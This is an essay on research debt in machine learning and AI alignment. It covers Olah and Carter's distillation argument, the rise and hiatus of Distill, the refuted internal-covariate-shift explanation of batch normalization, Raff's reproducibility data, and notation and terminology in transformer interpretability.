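# Research debt: bad abstractions and notation in machine learning and AI alignment

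## What Olah and Carter claimed, and what happened to their remedy

Research debt is the burden that researchers leave to their successors when they publish ideas without digesting them, explaining them or choosing good terms for them. Chris Olah and Shan Carter (2017), in *Research Debt*, modelled the phrase on "technical debt", programmers' term for code that is quick to write but causes trouble later. Both worked at Google Brain, and the essay appeared in Distill, an online journal they had launched two days earlier. Their remedy is distillation, which means reworking an idea so that it is easier to understand and use. They argue that distillation is a research contribution in its own right and that the field should treat it as one.

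Olah and Carter were writing for people in machine learning, who mostly study neural networks. A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic. The weights are the numbers that the network stores and keeps the same from one input to the next. The activations are the numbers that the layers compute from one particular input. Training adjusts the weights little by little to improve a score, called the training objective. For a language model, the score might measure the probability the model gave to the word that came next. Nobody writes the weights by hand, so a trained network comes with no description of its parts. Researchers have to make up words for what they find inside it, and later researchers inherit those words.

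Olah and Carter list four forms of debt. Poor exposition means that no good explanation of an important idea exists, so every reader has to struggle to understand it alone. Undigested ideas are still in the rough form in which they were first published, without the analogies and language that would make them easy to understand. The third form is bad abstractions and notation. An abstraction is a concept that groups many particulars under one name so that people can reason about them together, and notation is the symbols and layout in which a field writes things down. Fields often get stuck with the first ones anyone came up with. Noise means that there are far too many papers to read and no easy way to filter them. Olah and Carter attribute it partly to bad explanations, which make each paper slow to assess, and partly to a system that rewards people for publishing a lot. They think noise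 is the main way that experts experience research debt. Raemon quotes the whole list in *Distillation & Pedagogy*, a reference entry on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research.

Olah and Carter give two examples of bad conventions. Physicists call an object with extra electrons negative, so the official direction of an electric current is opposite to the electrons' motion. They also say pi is wrong. It relates a circle's circumference to its diameter, while most formulas use the radius, so a full turn is 2π and a quarter turn is π/2. A symbol for 2π would make these one turn and a quarter of one. Both examples are fairly mild. Students lose some time, and perhaps some marks, to the sign of the electron, but no physicist believes anything false because of it. The examples are good evidence that a field can get stuck with a clumsy convention, but not that the convention held the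 field back.

Olah and Carter mostly accept that rough ideas and loose terms are useful early on, and that a demand for polish would smother them. They write that young ideas naturally go through a stage of debt, like early prototypes in engineering. They complain that researchers publish the rough version and don't refine it further.

### What explaining costs, and what it saves

The argument about cost turns on interpretive labor, the effort of getting an idea across, which the person explaining and the person trying to understand split between them. Suppose N researchers all want to follow one another's work. Each spends *a* hours explaining their own work and *b* hours understanding the work of each of the other N − 1. The cost per person is then

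*a* + *b*(N − 1)

Olah and Carter give a rougher version in a footnote, *a* + *b*N, where *a* is the effort an author spends explaining an idea once and *b* is the effort each of N readers spends understanding it. Suppose, using invented figures, that authors raise *a* from 10 hours to 50, and that this cuts *b* from 5 hours to 3.

| Researchers (N) | Quick write-ups: 10 + 5(N − 1) | Careful write-ups: 50 + 3(N − 1) |
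|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55 hours | 77 hours |
| 21 | 110 hours | 110 hours |
| 100 | 505 hours | 347 hours |

If everyone writes carefully, each person spends 40 extra hours writing but saves 2 hours reading each colleague's work, so careful writing breaks even at 20 colleagues. If nobody can spare more than 200 hours (another invented figure), quick writers can keep up with one another in a group of up to 39, and careful writers in a group of up to 51. In larger groups, people specialize and stop reading work in neighboring specialties, which is how Olah and Carter explain the fragmentation of research.

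It also follows that refining a paper may not be worth the effort if few people will read it, which may well be true of most papers. Distill's editors (2021) wrote in *Distill Hiatus* that thousands of papers have an audience of "a handful", the same few researchers whom journals ask to review them. Forty more hours of work on such a paper would be wasted unless more people read it later, and an author can rarely know that in advance. It is therefore sensible to wait until an idea has proved popular before distilling it, although by then everyone who uses it has learned the bad notation.

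The sums also don't show who spends the time. In a group of 100 careful writers, one researcher who goes back to quick write-ups spends 307 hours, while the others each spend 347. Quick write-ups save that researcher time whatever the others do. This fits Olah and Carter's view that good researchers probably don't obscure their work on purpose, but that nobody has enough incentive to take time away from new results.

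### Saving time and making progress

Olah and Carter also claim that refining an idea is itself progress. The model used so far, which counts hours, can't support this claim because it treats the idea as fixed and changes only the time needed to learn it. To support it, they argue that good explanations "often involve transforming the idea", and that this can take as much effort and understanding as the original discovery. They add that researchers who can't explain an idea well often don't understand it as well as they could.

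The essay mostly asserts this, but Distill's editors (2018) give an example in *Distill Update 2018*. Gabriel Goh wrote an article for the journal about momentum, a training method in which each adjustment of the weights carries over part of the previous one, as a heavy ball keeps rolling. He built an interactive diagram of its behavior along the steep and shallow directions of a problem. While building it, he found gaps in his own thinking and was surprised by how momentum evens out the differences between these directions. It is harder to tell whether specialists in optimization learned anything from the article, and the editors were praising their own author.

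The mathematician William Thurston (1994) made a fuller argument in *On proof and progress in mathematics*, which Olah and Carter cite. He asked how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics, and thought it a mistake to begin by asking how they prove theorems. When Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-color theorem with a huge computer calculation, many mathematicians were unhappy. Thurston thought that few of them doubted the theorem, but that they wanted to understand it as well as know that it was true. If he is right that the goal is human understanding, then a clearer account of a known result is progress by definition.

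He had also tried two ways of communicating his work. As a young man he proved a series of striking theorems about foliations, a topic in geometry, and wrote them up in what he calls a "conventional, formidable mathematician's style", which relied on background that few readers shared. Within a couple of years people were leaving the subject, and graduate students stopped entering it. Colleagues told him, as a compliment, that he was killing the field, but he didn't think the interesting questions had run out. When he moved on to three-dimensional spaces, he concentrated on concepts and ways of thinking, and was slow to publish proofs. He sent out notes every couple of months to a mailing list that grew to about 1,200 people, and the subject thrived.

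It's unclear how much of the difference between foliations and Thurston's later subject came from better explanation, because two things changed at once. Thurston says people also abandoned foliations because he had left them too few theorems to get credit for. With the later subject he held proofs back, so other people could get credit too.

Thurston is Olah and Carter's best source, but he is also more cautious than they are about new names, which they call the user interface of research. Mathematicians once wrote out "a system of substitutions satisfying" certain conditions, and later they said "group". Thurston writes that such names made communication far easier, but "may or may not have represented advances in insight among experts".

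*Mathematical Illustration* (2026), a paper that discusses visual mathematics, recalls that Thurston was defending a result whose proof he never fully published, after Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had used his work as an example in their criticism of speculative mathematics. People who quote him often forget this context. In *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn granted that he had found real weaknesses in how mathematicians communicate. But they thought he was describing the understanding that a teacher wants for students, and had avoided the question of whether readers can rely on the published record. Thurston did say that he did not want the standards of proof weakened. Still, their complaint also applies to machine learning, where authors seldom have proofs to fall back on and a clear explanation can leave everybody feeling that they understand something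 false.

In September 2026, as AI systems were solving major open problems, 25 Fields medallists sided with Thurston. Their letter, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao et al., 2026), called problem-solving "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding and warned that rushed announcements leave no time to isolate the new ideas in a solution. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Timothy Gowers (2026) agreed with much of this, but not with ranking understanding above problem-solving. He wrote that some mathematicians want above all to solve problems and value understanding as a means to that end, and he didn't want to tell them, or himself, that their temperament was wrong. Such mathematicians can still count refinement as progress, but only when it lets people do something they couldn't do before. This standard is harder to meet than Thurston's, and more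 useful because outsiders can check it.

### A journal for explanations

The journal Distill was meant to remedy researchers' neglect of distillation, which went unrewarded, by letting them publish it. Carter and Olah (2017) announced the journal in *Distill: Supporting Clarity in Machine Learning*, arguing that notations, analogies and explanations are central to science. OpenAI and DeepMind were among the backers. According to Y Combinator's launch post, *Distill*, the journal would take both original research and expository articles. Olah gave up his own site for it, telling readers of his blog (2017) that his articles there had been read more than two million times.

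By August 2018 Distill had published 12 papers, with more than 2.9 million views and an average of 23 citations each. But the work was exhausting its editors. Few researchers could design the kind of article the journal wanted, so the editors taught them, unpaid and on top of their regular jobs, which could take 20 to 80 hours per article. That time was well spent for readers. The papers averaged about 240,000 views each, so even 80 hours of help would be recovered if each view saved a little over one second. Not every view came from a researcher who needed the paper, but the threshold is low enough to allow for many views that saved no time. But the time readers saved didn't reduce the workload of the few volunteers who gave the help.

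In July 2021 the editors, including Olah, put the journal on a one-year hiatus, "which may be extended indefinitely". Olah was one of the four people who drafted the statement. The editors no longer believed the journal's founding theory, that a proper journal would let authors get academic credit for explanations. They wrote that liberal institutions take a good article seriously wherever it appears, and that conservative ones remained unpersuaded. They thought the main obstacles to writing such articles were the effort and the rare combination of scientific and design skill required, rather than the lack of a venue. Editors had often spent 50 hours or more on an early article, about as much work as writing a short one themselves. They had also tried to mentor authors whose work they might then have to reject, and several editors burned out.

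This means the journal failed as a remedy. The evidence is the editors' testimony, without a count of hires or promotions, but they had strong reason to hope for the opposite. Olah and Carter's diagnosis survives, because nothing in the statement suggests that papers had become clearer or ideas better digested, but one part of it needs changing. In 2017 they put the lack of recognition at the root of the problem, and four years later the editors put effort and skill first. Some of that is specific to Distill, because interactive graphics take more work than almost any other form of distillation and require web development skills that a good survey or a better definition doesn't.

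Hamidah Oderinwale's *Distilling Research at Scale* (2025) found that Distill has no successor and that academic incentives still rarely reward explaining research. She proposes building explanations from reusable parts so that authors needn't start from scratch. In November 2025 the machine learning journal TMLR announced a web format that allows interactive figures, and ICLR's *A more open process* describes how the conference reviews blog posts. Both are venues, and the Distill editors had decided that a lack of venues was not the bottleneck.

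The hope that explanatory work can earn academic credit has meanwhile returned in mathematics. In *If math is more than proof*, Grant Sanderson (2026) wants universities to honor "motivated explanations", which answer the question "how would you think of that?" Sanderson makes mathematics videos for a living and admits he is biased. His working test is whether it is clear where each new idea in an explanation comes from. He concedes that the answer is never as clear-cut as whether a proof is correct. That matters for hiring, because committees can count theorems and papers far more easily than they can agree on which explanations are illuminating.

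### Can language models do the explaining?

In 2017 a reader who got stuck on a paper had to find a colleague to explain it. Now a language model will explain it at any time, at whatever level the reader likes, and answer follow-up questions. In the cost model, *b* falls without anybody raising *a*. If a language model cut the reader's share to one hour, quick write-ups in a group of 100 would take each person 109 hours, far less than the 347 hours for careful writing without a language model. It is therefore unclear why anyone would still pay for distillers.

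In *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), published by the site Proofs and Prompts, Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind argues that experts have always built on theorems they haven't fully digested, and that understanding is "in some sense, a luxury". The other respondent, M. Levent Doğan, values understanding but asks why anyone should expect AI to excel at proving theorems and go no further.

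Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, finds that AI-written proofs have nearly flawless grammar but often dwell on trivial steps and hurry past the new ones. He also thinks a text can be too smooth, because a human author who found a step hard tends to leave traces, such as an apology or an unusually careful lemma, that show the reader where to slow down. Without them a proof may be "easy to read and hard to learn from". Frank Calegari (2026), in *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it*, calls the more than 700 papers that OpenAI released in October 2026 "atrociously written" despite some tremendous ideas. He wants mathematicians to sort through them and departments to reward that work when they hire. At that volume, AI adds to research debt primarily by adding noise.

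But Tao and Calegari are judging how AI systems write up mathematics. Explaining someone else's machine learning paper to one person, who can interrupt, is a different and probably easier task. Tao himself expects AI exposition to improve considerably, so the case for distillation shouldn't rest on the models' bad prose.

Even if the explanations are excellent, a hundred researchers who ask a model about the same confusing paper will each get a different one, with its own analogies and its own substitutes for the awkward terms. Each saves time, but when two of them meet, the only vocabulary they share is still the paper's. Thurston's 1,200 correspondents, by contrast, read the same notes, and many worked through them together in seminars, so they came to share a way of thinking. Tao makes a similar point about the slow process of finding the right proof of a result and working it into the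 textbooks. This process takes broad agreement, and he considers it the stage least open to automation.

A model could propose a better term, and because so many people consult the same few models, the term might spread faster than it would through a textbook. That would be distillation even if a model wrote it, and people would still have to agree to use the term. Until they do, models learn the field's language from its papers, including their inconsistent usage. Researchers already use "feature" and "inner alignment" in several senses, so two colleagues can each ask a model to explain one of these terms, get clear and defensible but different answers, and continue to misunderstand each other.

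## Machine learning: an explanation that failed its test, and the cost of unclear papers

Olah and Carter took their examples of bad conventions from physics and mathematics. A year later, in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) gave many examples from machine learning, including some from their own papers. They wrote to start a debate at a workshop, and they admit they are speculating when they say the bad habits were becoming more common, but their examples are specific enough to check.

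### Names and equations that mislead

Some of their complaints are about suggestive definitions, which give a technical meaning to a word that already has an everyday one, such as "curiosity" or "fear" as the name of a technique. Readers may then assume the everyday meaning applies, though no one has argued that it does. Lipton and Steinhardt point out that once a paper has defined such a word, later authors will confuse their readers whether they keep it or replace it. This is research debt in the strict sense, because the people who have to deal with the confusion didn't choose the name.

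Overloading means taking a term with a precise technical meaning and using it for something else. A convolution slides a small filter across an image, and "deconvolution" is the mathematical name for reversing one. People in deep learning began using the word for upconvolution, a different operation common in networks that generate images. One paper that tried to clear up the confusion still used both names, as "upconvolution (deconvolution)".

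Lipton and Steinhardt use Marvin Minsky's phrase "suitcase words" for words that pack several meanings together. "Generalization", for example, can mean that a model does well on new examples from the same source as its training data, or that it does well in the real world. Anyone who confuses the two will overestimate the model. Lipton and Steinhardt object to using such words in technical arguments, but they think "artificial intelligence" is a fine name for a university department.

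They also complain about "mathiness", mathematics that impresses readers without making anything clearer. The paper that introduced Adam, a popular training method, included a theorem that it would converge on convex problems, where any solution that small changes can't improve is the best one overall. Training a neural network isn't a convex problem, so the theorem had little to do with the paper's results. Its proof later turned out to be wrong, though Adam worked well anyway. Lipton recalls that when he was a student, an experienced colleague told him a paper needed more equations, because reviewers take them as a sign of depth.

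### Batch normalization and its explanation

Their main example of speculation presented as explanation is internal covariate shift. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015) used this term in *Batch Normalization* to explain why their new training technique worked.

Networks usually train on small batches of examples. Batch normalization takes the values of one activation across a batch and rescales them so that their mean is zero and their variance is one. If *x* is the value for one example, and μ and σ² are the mean and variance over the batch, then

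*x̂* = (*x* − μ) / √(σ² + ε)

*y* = γ*x̂* + β

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. Training adjusts γ and β along with the weights, so it can set a different scale and average, or undo the normalization, if that works better. The next part of the network receives *y*.

Suppose an activation takes the values 2, 2, 6 and 6 on a batch of four examples. The mean is 4 and the standard deviation is 2, so the normalized values are −1, −1, 1 and 1 (ignoring ε). If the earlier layers then change so that the same examples give 20, 20, 60 and 60, the normalized values stay the same.

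Ioffe and Szegedy thought the technique worked because of this steadiness. Covariate shift is an older term for a change in the inputs to a learning system, as when someone trains a model on sharp photographs and then uses it on blurry ones. Ioffe and Szegedy applied the idea to a single layer. Its inputs are the outputs of the layers before it, so whenever training changes the earlier weights, the distribution of those inputs changes and the layer has to readjust. They called this internal covariate shift and argued that batch normalization speeds up training by reducing it. With batch normalization, one of the best image classifiers of the time did reach the same accuracy in a fourteenth of the training steps.

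Lipton and Steinhardt objected that the explanation was too vague to be true or false. There are many ways to measure how far a distribution has moved, and Ioffe and Szegedy never chose one. They also used "covariate shift" more broadly than its original meaning, in which the inputs change but the right answer for any given input stays the same. This may not hold for a layer in the middle of a network, because once the earlier layers have changed, the same input to that layer can come from a different photograph.

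By 2018 the explanation had spread anyway. *Normalization Propagation* (2016) credited Ioffe and Szegedy with identifying "an important problem" and proposed another way to remove it. Another paper called the problem "well-known". The batch normalization paper was the first Google Scholar result for "covariate shift".

### The noise experiment

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018) tested this explanation in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* They trained a standard image network to sort small photographs into ten categories, with and without batch normalization. The normalized network trained much faster and scored 83% on new photographs, compared with 80% for the other. But when they plotted the inputs to individual layers during training, the mean and variance were about equally stable in both networks.

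They then deliberately made the inputs unstable by adding random noise to every activation after each batch normalization layer. The noise had a nonzero mean and a variance other than one, and its distribution changed at every training step, so the layers that followed kept receiving differently distributed inputs. If batch normalization worked by keeping distributions steady, the noise should have destroyed most of the benefit. But the noisy network trained nearly as well as the ordinary normalized one and much better than the network without normalization, even though the latter had more stable distributions.

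The same amount of noise stopped the unnormalized network from training at all, so unstable inputs can be harmful. Batch normalization may help a network cope with shifting inputs, but that wouldn't support Ioffe and Szegedy's explanation, which was that it helps by reducing the shift.

Another possible reply is that the mean and variance are the wrong things to measure. Santurkar and colleagues therefore tried a definition closer to the original worry, which was that each layer has to keep readjusting. It uses the gradient, which gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss (the error that training reduces) changes as that weight changes. Training moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Let *G* be the gradient for one layer at the current weights. Let *G′* be the gradient for the same layer on the same batch, after all the earlier layers have taken their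 step but before this layer has taken its own. The internal covariate shift of the layer is then the distance between the two:

‖*G* − *G′*‖

If the distance is zero, the earlier layers' step makes no difference to how this layer should change. By this measure, networks with batch normalization often had more internal covariate shift than networks without it. The clearest case was a 25-layer network with only linear layers, which showed almost no shift throughout training when it wasn't normalized. With normalization, *G* and *G′* were almost uncorrelated, yet the network trained far better.

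*An Internal Covariate Shift Bounding Algorithm for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) keeps the concept but gives another reason not to aim for zero shift. When gradients vanish, the weights stop moving, so the shift disappears and the network learns nothing. It proposes controlling the shift instead of eliminating it.

Santurkar and colleagues report detailed results for only two kinds of network, and say that preliminary tests on others looked similar. This is limited evidence for a new theory of training, but it's enough to refute the old one, which was supposed to explain why batch normalization helps deep networks in general.

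### A replacement with problems of its own

Santurkar and colleagues proposed instead that batch normalization makes the loss smoother. The loss is like the height of a landscape in which each position is a setting of the weights. If the landscape is rugged, the downhill direction at one point may be wrong a short distance away, so training has to take small steps. A smoother landscape allows bigger steps because the direction stays good for longer. They measured how much the gradient changed as they moved along it, and found that early in training the change was almost a hundred times smaller with batch normalization. They also proved, under some assumptions, that adding a batch normalization layer improves bounds on how steep the loss is and how quickly its slope changes.

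Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, disputed part of this. Their argument starts from a simple case in which the loss along one direction is ½*ax*², where *a* is the curvature. The gradient is *ax*, so a step of size η takes *x* to (1 − η*a*)*x*. If *a* is greater than 2/η, then 1 − η*a* is below −1, so every step overshoots the bottom and lands farther away on the other side. With a step size of 0.1, this happens when the curvature is above 20.

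Cohen and colleagues found that the greatest curvature usually rises to about that limit, 2/η, and then stays there. The loss fluctuates but keeps falling over longer periods instead of diverging. This happened with and without batch normalization, so the step size, not the normalization, determined how sharp the landscape was along the path training took.

Cohen and colleagues also reexamined the 2018 evidence. In one of Santurkar and colleagues' plots, for training with a step size of 0.1, the smoothness measure hovers around 20 in both networks, which is the value the formula gives. In another experiment the unnormalized network looked much rougher, but Santurkar and colleagues had measured smoothness over distances 30 times longer than the training steps. When Cohen and colleagues measured over the real step length, the difference vanished. They concluded that there is "no evidence" that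 batch normalization makes the path smoother, though they allow that the longer-range result may explain why it permits larger steps. For this comparison they trained on the whole dataset at once, which is rarely done in practice, and they trained their image networks on only 5,000 photographs. Even so, the normalized network trained faster at every step size they tried, and smoothness along the path can't be the reason.

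A theoretical paper, *The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks* (2025), is more favorable to the smoothing view. It proves that the loss of an unnormalized network can be extremely sharp at some points, and that normalization can reduce this sharpness by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of normalization steps. This doesn't contradict Cohen and colleagues, because they measured sharpness at points reached during training, while the theorem concerns the sharpest points anywhere.

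Santurkar and colleagues had also offered a proof that batch normalization gives training a better starting point. Dannemann and Junike (2025), in *Batch normalization does not improve initialization*, found a counterexample with one neuron and three data points. They start the two weights at (1, 3), the best setting without normalization. The 2018 lemma then implies that (1, 3) is also an optimum with normalization, but it can't be, because the gradient there isn't zero. The counterexample disproves the lemma and doesn't affect the separate theorems about smoothness. The paper's title overstates the result, since one bad case doesn't show that batch normalization never helps with the starting point.

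The case against internal covariate shift has held up better than the explanation proposed in its place. *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) suggests another explanation, that the technique helps by separating the length of a layer's weights from their direction, so that training can adjust each independently. *Stable Coresets via Posterior Sampling* (2025) still describes a full theory of batch normalization's stabilizing effect as "an open question".

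Some recent textbooks still give the refuted explanation. The main text of *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) says that normalization is used to "resolve the problem of internal covariate shift". *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) says that without it, later layers are "constantly chasing a moving target". *Machine Learning* (2025) gives the same reason. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) prefers the smoothing explanation but calls the two views "complementary", which is hard to reconcile with the noise experiment. *Bug or Feature²* (2026), a research paper, cites Santurkar and colleagues for "additional benefits beyond distributional stability", although they had argued that stability has little to do with why normalization works. Five texts are too few to represent the field, but they show that an explanation can stay in use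 eight years after it was refuted, partly because people cite the refutation as if it added to the explanation.

### What the wrong explanation cost

The wrong explanation may have done very little harm to engineering. By 2018 most deep learning models used batch normalization by default, and nobody needed to believe the explanation to apply the formula. It had even led Ioffe and Szegedy to a very good technique, which is a reason to let people publish loose concepts early. Later work that took the explanation on trust could be useful too. *Normalization Propagation* set out to remove internal covariate shift, and its method also avoided a real limitation of batch normalization, which doesn't work on a batch of one.

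If the standard explanation did any practical harm, it was probably by discouraging people from trying alternatives. Santurkar and colleagues tested schemes that divide activations by other measures of their size, such as the average absolute value. These schemes produced larger shifts in distribution than no normalization, so anyone guided by the standard explanation would have had no reason to try them. Yet networks using them trained about as well as those using batch normalization, and one scheme did better on the linear network. Still, the explanation didn't deter designers for long. *Bug or Feature²* notes that newer architectures increasingly use RMSNorm, a method from 2019 that rescales activations without bringing their mean to zero.

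The debt therefore mostly harmed understanding. Students still learn an explanation that failed its test. The correct explanation is still unsettled, and researchers have to work through a decade of papers to learn that.

### Do unclear papers cost measurable effort?

A wrong explanation does little harm to someone who only wants to use a clear formula, but an unclear description of the method itself does more. Raff (2019) tried to measure this effect in *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*. Between 2012 and 2017, he had tried to implement the methods in 255 papers, published from 1984 onwards, without looking at the authors' code. He counted a paper as reproduced if his own code confirmed at least 75% of its claims, with some leeway on exact numbers. He then recorded 26 features of each paper and tested which were associated with success.

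Raff reproduced 162 of the 255 papers, or 63.5%. In a passage warning about research debt in *Towards a Categorical Foundation of Deep Learning*, Crescenzi (2024) wrongly cites Raff as finding that more than half were not reproducible. The 93 failures come to about 36%.

Of all the features, readability had the strongest relationship with success. Raff defined it as the number of times he had to read a paper before he felt he had implemented the whole method and had only bugs left to fix. This is close to a direct measure of the reader's share of the work in the cost model.

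| Readability | Readings needed | Papers | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1 | 45 | 45 (100%) |
| Good | 2–3 | 78 | 70 (90%) |
| Ok | 4–5 | 57 | 33 (58%) |
| Low | 6 or more | 75 | 14 (19%) |

Papers with more equations per page were less likely to be reproducible. The excellent papers averaged 2.25 equations a page, while the other groups averaged 3.6 to 3.9. Raff checked whether this was because harder algorithms need more equations, and found no significant link between an algorithm's difficulty and the number of equations.

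Pseudocode, an outline of an algorithm partway between prose and a program, had a less obvious relationship to reproducibility. Raff reproduced 82% of the papers whose pseudocode was nearly as detailed as real code, but also 73% of those with none. The rate was lowest, at 40%, for papers whose pseudocode listed terse steps and often referred the reader to other parts of the paper for details. Incomplete pseudocode seems to be worse than none, perhaps because authors who omit pseudocode have to explain the method properly in the text.

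Raff expected figures that illustrate an idea and toy examples to help, but neither had a significant relationship with readability or success. This is some evidence against Distill's faith in diagrams. He counted the figures without judging their quality, so the result tells us little about a diagram that took 50 hours to design, but it does suggest that adding a picture isn't enough.

Raff emailed authors with questions about 50 papers. He reproduced 22 of the 26 papers whose authors replied, but only 1 of the 24 whose authors didn't. The replies may have supplied what the papers had left out. Authors who answer email may also write more careful papers, and Raff suggests that a reply may have motivated him to keep going.

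The same problem affects the readability scores. A person who can't get a method to work tends to reread the paper, so some papers may have low scores because the attempt was failing. Raff took the number of readings from notes he had kept over the years, but he put the dataset together later, when he knew which attempts had succeeded. He alone read, scored and implemented the papers. Many described methods he wanted for his own software library, including well-known algorithms for which he had lecture notes to help him. A specialist in another area might have found different papers easy. Raff reproduced every paper he rated excellent for readability, but an author can't infer from this how much a rewrite would improve the odds.

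Raff (2021), in *Research Reproducibility as a Survival Analysis*, used the same papers to study how long each reproduction took. Survival analysis is a method used in medicine to model how long patients survive. Raff modeled the time until a successful reproduction instead, so shorter times were better. He could work out the time from starting on a paper to finishing the code for only 90 of the 162 successes. Half took less than about 54 days, but the average was 219 because a few took years. These are calendar days, so they include time he spent on other things. He had no times for the failures and assumed 219 days of effort for each.

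In Raff's simpler model, excellent readability multiplied the rate of successful reproduction at any given moment by about 4.5, and low readability cut it to about a quarter. He describes these figures as changes in the time itself, which the model doesn't strictly support, but more readable papers were clearly reproduced faster. A more flexible model found that papers with no equations took longer to reproduce, while those with up to about five per page took less time. This would make sense if a few equations clarify what the text leaves ambiguous, but too many make the method hard to follow. The evidence is thin, though, because the simpler model found no significant effect of equations on time.

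Clearer writing would fix only some of the failures. *Sources of Irreproducibility in Machine Learning* (Gundersen, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2023) lists 41 choices in experimental design that can lead to false conclusions, from weak comparisons to the order of the training data. It describes an earlier experiment in which 16 identical training runs of one model gave accuracies between 9% and 99%, so a reader could follow a perfectly clear description of that model and still get a different result. Raff's figures also come only from his own attempts to code the methods in papers published before 2018. Now that language models can draft an implementation, a clumsy explanation may delay a reader by fewer days, but these tools can also fill in a missing step with a plausible guess that the reader never notices.

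## Interpretability: rewriting attention, and the disputed word "feature"

The papers Raff struggled with described methods that somebody had designed, but a trained network has no designer to name its parts. Chris Olah went on to study such networks at Anthropic, an AI company, in a field called mechanistic interpretability. Its researchers use a network's weights and activations to try to work out how it computes its outputs.

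### A better notation for attention

A transformer is the kind of network behind modern language models. It splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. Every layer adds to these vectors. Attention heads are the parts that move information from one token to another.

Let *x*ᵢ be the vector for token *i*. In the usual description, a head multiplies it by three matrices of weights to get a query, a key and a value:

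*q*ᵢ = *W*_Q *x*ᵢ,  *k*ᵢ = *W*_K *x*ᵢ,  *v*ᵢ = *W*_V *x*ᵢ

Teachers often compare the query to a search term, the key to a label and the value to the content behind the label. The head multiplies the query of token *i* by the key of token *j*, entry by entry, and adds up the products to get a score. The softmax function turns the scores for token *i* into positive weights *A*ᵢⱼ that sum to one. The head then averages the values using these weights, multiplies the average by an output matrix *W*_O and adds the product to *x*ᵢ.

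Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, a paper that Olah also worked on, put the definitions into the formulas and collected the matrices:

score = *x*ᵢᵀ (*W*_Qᵀ *W*_K) *x*ⱼ

output = Σⱼ *A*ᵢⱼ (*W*_O *W*_V) *x*ⱼ

The query and key matrices now appear only as a product, and so do the value and output matrices. The product *W*_Qᵀ*W*_K determines which tokens the head attends to, and *W*_O*W*_V determines what it copies from them.

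Describing attention in terms of queries and keys is misleading because it suggests that each means something separately. Suppose a query and a key are single numbers, 3 and 4, so the score is 12. Doubling every query and halving every key gives 6 × 2, which is still 12, so the head behaves exactly as before. More generally, replacing *W*_Q with *MW*_Q and *W*_K with (*M*ᵀ)⁻¹*W*_K leaves the scores unchanged for any invertible matrix *M*. A pattern in the keys alone may therefore be an accident of training.

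The old notation exists because it matches efficient code. If the token vectors have 768 entries and the head works with 64, *W*_Q and *W*_K contain 98,304 weights between them, while their product has 589,824 entries. Elhage and colleagues say that running a model with the products would be "horribly inefficient". Programmers therefore have a good reason to keep queries and keys, whereas physicists are stuck with the sign of the electron through an accident of history. Multiplying the two matrices together still makes sense for people who want to understand the model.

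### What the new notation helped to find

In a network with little more than a single attention layer, each head reduces to two large tables. One gives the attention score for every pair of current and earlier tokens. The other gives how much attending to each earlier token raises the probability of each possible next token. A head that has learned "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also make the mistaken phrases "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely, because neither table covers all three words at once.

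In two-layer models, Elhage and colleagues found heads that continue a sequence that has occurred before, which they named induction heads. Suppose a text contains "Mr Dursley" and later another "Mr". A head in the first layer has already added information about the previous token to each token's vector, so the vector for "Dursley" records that "Mr" came before it. The induction head, in the second layer, compares the current token, the second "Mr", with these records. It matches the record at "Dursley" and raises the probability that "Dursley" comes next.

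To test this account, Elhage and colleagues gave a model random tokens repeated three times, so ordinary patterns of language couldn't help, and the induction heads still attended to the right places. They also used the new notation to check the weights. If a head copies, its value-output product should mostly have positive eigenvalues, which roughly means that groups of tokens raise their own probability. The induction heads scored extremely high on this measure and on a similar one for matching. Elhage and colleagues warn that positive eigenvalues are strong evidence of copying but don't prove it.

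Somebody might have spotted induction heads by plotting where each head attends. Explaining how two heads in different layers combine to produce the pattern would have been harder, and the rewriting reduced that to multiplying matrices. The rewriting therefore meets Gowers's stricter standard for progress, at least in small models without MLP layers. Those layers are the other main component of a transformer and hold about two thirds of the parameters in a standard one.

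The rewriting was also fairly safe because it is algebraically equivalent to the old description. It could have turned out to be useless, but it could not have turned out to be false the way internal covariate shift did.

It does need amending for many newer models. Elhage and colleagues mostly left out how heads handle the order of tokens, because there were several competing methods and they "would complicate our equations". One of these methods, rotary encoding, has since become very common. It rotates each query and key by angles that grow with the token's position. Only the difference between the two rotations affects the score, which becomes

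score = *x*ᵢᵀ *W*_Qᵀ *R*ⱼ₋ᵢ *W*_K *x*ⱼ

where *R*ⱼ₋ᵢ is the rotation for the distance between the two tokens. One matrix no longer settles where the head looks, because there is a different one for each distance. Doubling the queries and halving the keys still changes nothing. But most choices of *M* no longer cancel, because *R* now stands in the way, so some of the structure in the separate queries and keys is real after all. What the head copies is unaffected.

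### Three meanings of "feature"

Researchers also need a word for the things that a network represents. They say "feature", and they mean at least three things by it.

When asked to define features, interpretability researchers tend to call them the network's real computational units, like the variables in a program. So far they can confidently identify such units only in tiny networks trained on simple algorithms, and even that is difficult. In one network that had learned clock arithmetic, researchers first described a component as multiplying two quantities, but didn't know how it did so. Researchers later guessed at the method, then replaced that guess after finding that the component approximates an integral.

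In practice, people call a property of the input a feature if the network represents it and they can manipulate that representation with sensible results. If strengthening a pattern of activations makes a model write in French, they say the model has a French feature, whether or not French is a unit in the model's computation.

In theoretical work and toy models, features are given. The experimenter makes up a list of quantities, feeds them to a small network and studies how the network stores them.

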